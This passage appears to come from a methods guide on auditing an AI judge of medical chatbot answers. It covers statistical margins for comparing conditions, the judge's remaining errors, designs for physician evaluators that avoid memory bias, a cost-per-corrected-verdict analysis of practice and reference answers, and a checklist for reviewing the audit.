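| Overlap | −2 | 8.2 | 3.2 |

The auditor would now need about 765 cases instead of 20,200 to estimate the overlap to within two points. The reduction depends on how many verdicts change, which nobody knows in advance. As a rule of thumb for planning, Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found that the margin for a difference between two models on the same questions is usually close to the margin for one model's accuracy, which would be about 4.8 points for this judge. The software library *evalci* (2026) can simulate the power of a comparison for different degrees of correlation between the results.

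An AI judge may also give different verdicts on the same case in different runs, so averaging several runs can narrow the margins further. Using a set of 164 programming problems, Wang found that testing both models on the same problems reduced the typical standard error of a comparison from about 6 points to 4, and that averaging repeated answers as well reduced it to 1 or 2. These figures are for models that solve problems, and the gain for a judge may be smaller if its verdicts are more consistent than these models' answers.

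However, repeated verdicts on one case don't count as extra cases. Related cases, such as several answers to the same patient's question, need similar care. Miller found that allowing for such groups tripled the standard error on one reading test. Mistakes of this kind seem common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluations of language models report standard errors 40 to 60% too small. The margins above also leave out chance differences between training runs.

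### The errors that remain

With both remedies, the judge still gets 27 of the 300 cases wrong. The remedies caused 12 of these errors, in which the judge rejected good answers that it had originally passed. Six were rejected because of practice, perhaps because the judge learned to mark down a style that usually goes with bad answers. The other six were rejected when the judge saw a reference answer, perhaps because they gave sound advice that differed from the reference.

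The judge got the other 15 wrong in every condition, passing 13 bad answers and rejecting 2 good ones. It may not understand the medicine even with a correct answer beside it, or it may need more than 2,000 practice cases. Some of the labels may also be wrong, and the panel may have missed some contested cases. To narrow down the causes, the auditor can have new physicians recheck the labels of these cases and of a random sample of the rest, then test whether the judge can explain each confirmed flaw when told where it is.

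With both remedies, the judge's accuracy is 91%, slightly above its 90% in validation. But the judge had no reference answers in validation, so the new chatbot's answers may still be harder to judge than the old one's. If reference answers would have raised its validation accuracy to 96%, a difference of five points would remain.

### If the evaluator is a person

A physician who judges the same answer four times may remember it. *Memory bias in observer-performance literature* (Haygood, Smith and Sun, 2018) reviewed 110 experiments in which people judged medical images. Memory could have affected 68 of them, and 15 of those showed the conditions in an order that could have biased the result. Researchers who left a gap between viewings typically waited two weeks. In one earlier study, 50 days was long enough to remove any conscious memory of the images. But people tend to remember difficult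 cases longest, and their standards may change during a long gap, according to *Systematic review of the performance evaluation of clinicians*.

Another common precaution is to swap the conditions. In *A multicenter study of artificial intelligence-aided software*, 16 readers each looked at 30 prostate scans, using AI for half of them, and four weeks later read the same scans using AI for the other half. Swapping works less well with reference answers, because a physician who has read the correct answer may still remember it a month later. It doesn't work at all when the condition being tested is practice, and *Designing a stepped wedge trial* generally advises against it in trials that train health workers.

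The auditor can avoid these problems by never showing anyone the same case twice. Half of the physicians, chosen at random, practise on the new chatbot's answers and the others on the old chatbot's. Everyone then judges all 300 cases once. Within each group, half of the physicians get reference answers for the first 150 cases and the rest for the other 150. Different physicians therefore judge each case in each of the four conditions.

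The effect of reference answers is now measured within each physician, so differences in physicians' general ability cancel out. They also cancel out of the overlap, which is the difference between the two groups in how much reference answers help. The effect of practice is still measured between groups, so estimating it takes many physicians.

### Deciding what to buy

Suppose the company expects to replace its chatbot every year, so evaluators need new practice each year. This costs $60,000 a year, including labels for 2,000 answers. Reference answers for all 10,000 sampled questions cost $120,000 a year. Each percentage point of accuracy adds 100 correct verdicts a year.

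| Purchase | Points gained | Cost per point | Cost per corrected verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice alone | 7 | $8,600 | $86 |
| Reference answers alone | 10 | $12,000 | $120 |
| Practice added to reference answers | 5 | $12,000 | $120 |
| Reference answers added to practice | 8 | $15,000 | $150 |

The company should buy neither remedy if a corrected verdict is worth less than $86 to it, only practice if it is worth between $86 and $150, and both if it is worth more than $150. Using the averaged effects would lead to the wrong choice for some of these values. On average, reference answers cost $133 per corrected verdict, so a company that valued a corrected verdict at $140 would buy both remedies, even though reference answers cost $150 per corrected verdict once the judge has practised.

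Approving a bad medical answer is also worse than rejecting a good one. Suppose the company values catching a bad answer at $300 and avoiding a wrongful rejection at $20. With practice, evaluators catch about 700 more bad answers a year, worth $210,000. With reference answers as well, they catch another 600 and avoid 200 wrongful rejections, worth $184,000 in total. Each remedy is worth more than it costs, so the company pays for both.

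The case for practice is stronger than the case for reference answers. Given the margins of error in the same-case design, reference answers might add only 4.2 points after practice. If their dollar benefit shrank in proportion, they would be worth about $97,000 a year, and the company would lose $23,000 a year by using them. At the best estimate of 8 points, the company would gain $64,000 a year.

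### A checklist for reviewing the audit

The checklist that Kahan and colleagues provide for factorial trials is easy to adapt. Someone who took no part in the audit should be able to answer yes to these questions from its written record:

1. Did the auditor fix the conditions, the amount of practice and the main comparisons before seeing any results?
2. Did the test cases come from a random sample of deployment cases, and does the record state how many were contested?
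3. Did qualified people check the reference labels and the reference answers?
4. Did the conditions differ only in practice and reference answers, with no question used in both training and testing?
5. Does the record give the true and false acceptance rates for all four conditions?
6. Does each figure for a remedy's effect state whether the other remedy was present, absent or averaged over?
7. Does the record give the overlap with its margin, without treating a non-significant result as proof that there is none?
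8. Do the margins allow for cases that appear in several conditions, related cases and repeated verdicts?
9. Does the cost comparison use what each remedy adds to those already bought, and show how the decision would change if the true gain were smaller?
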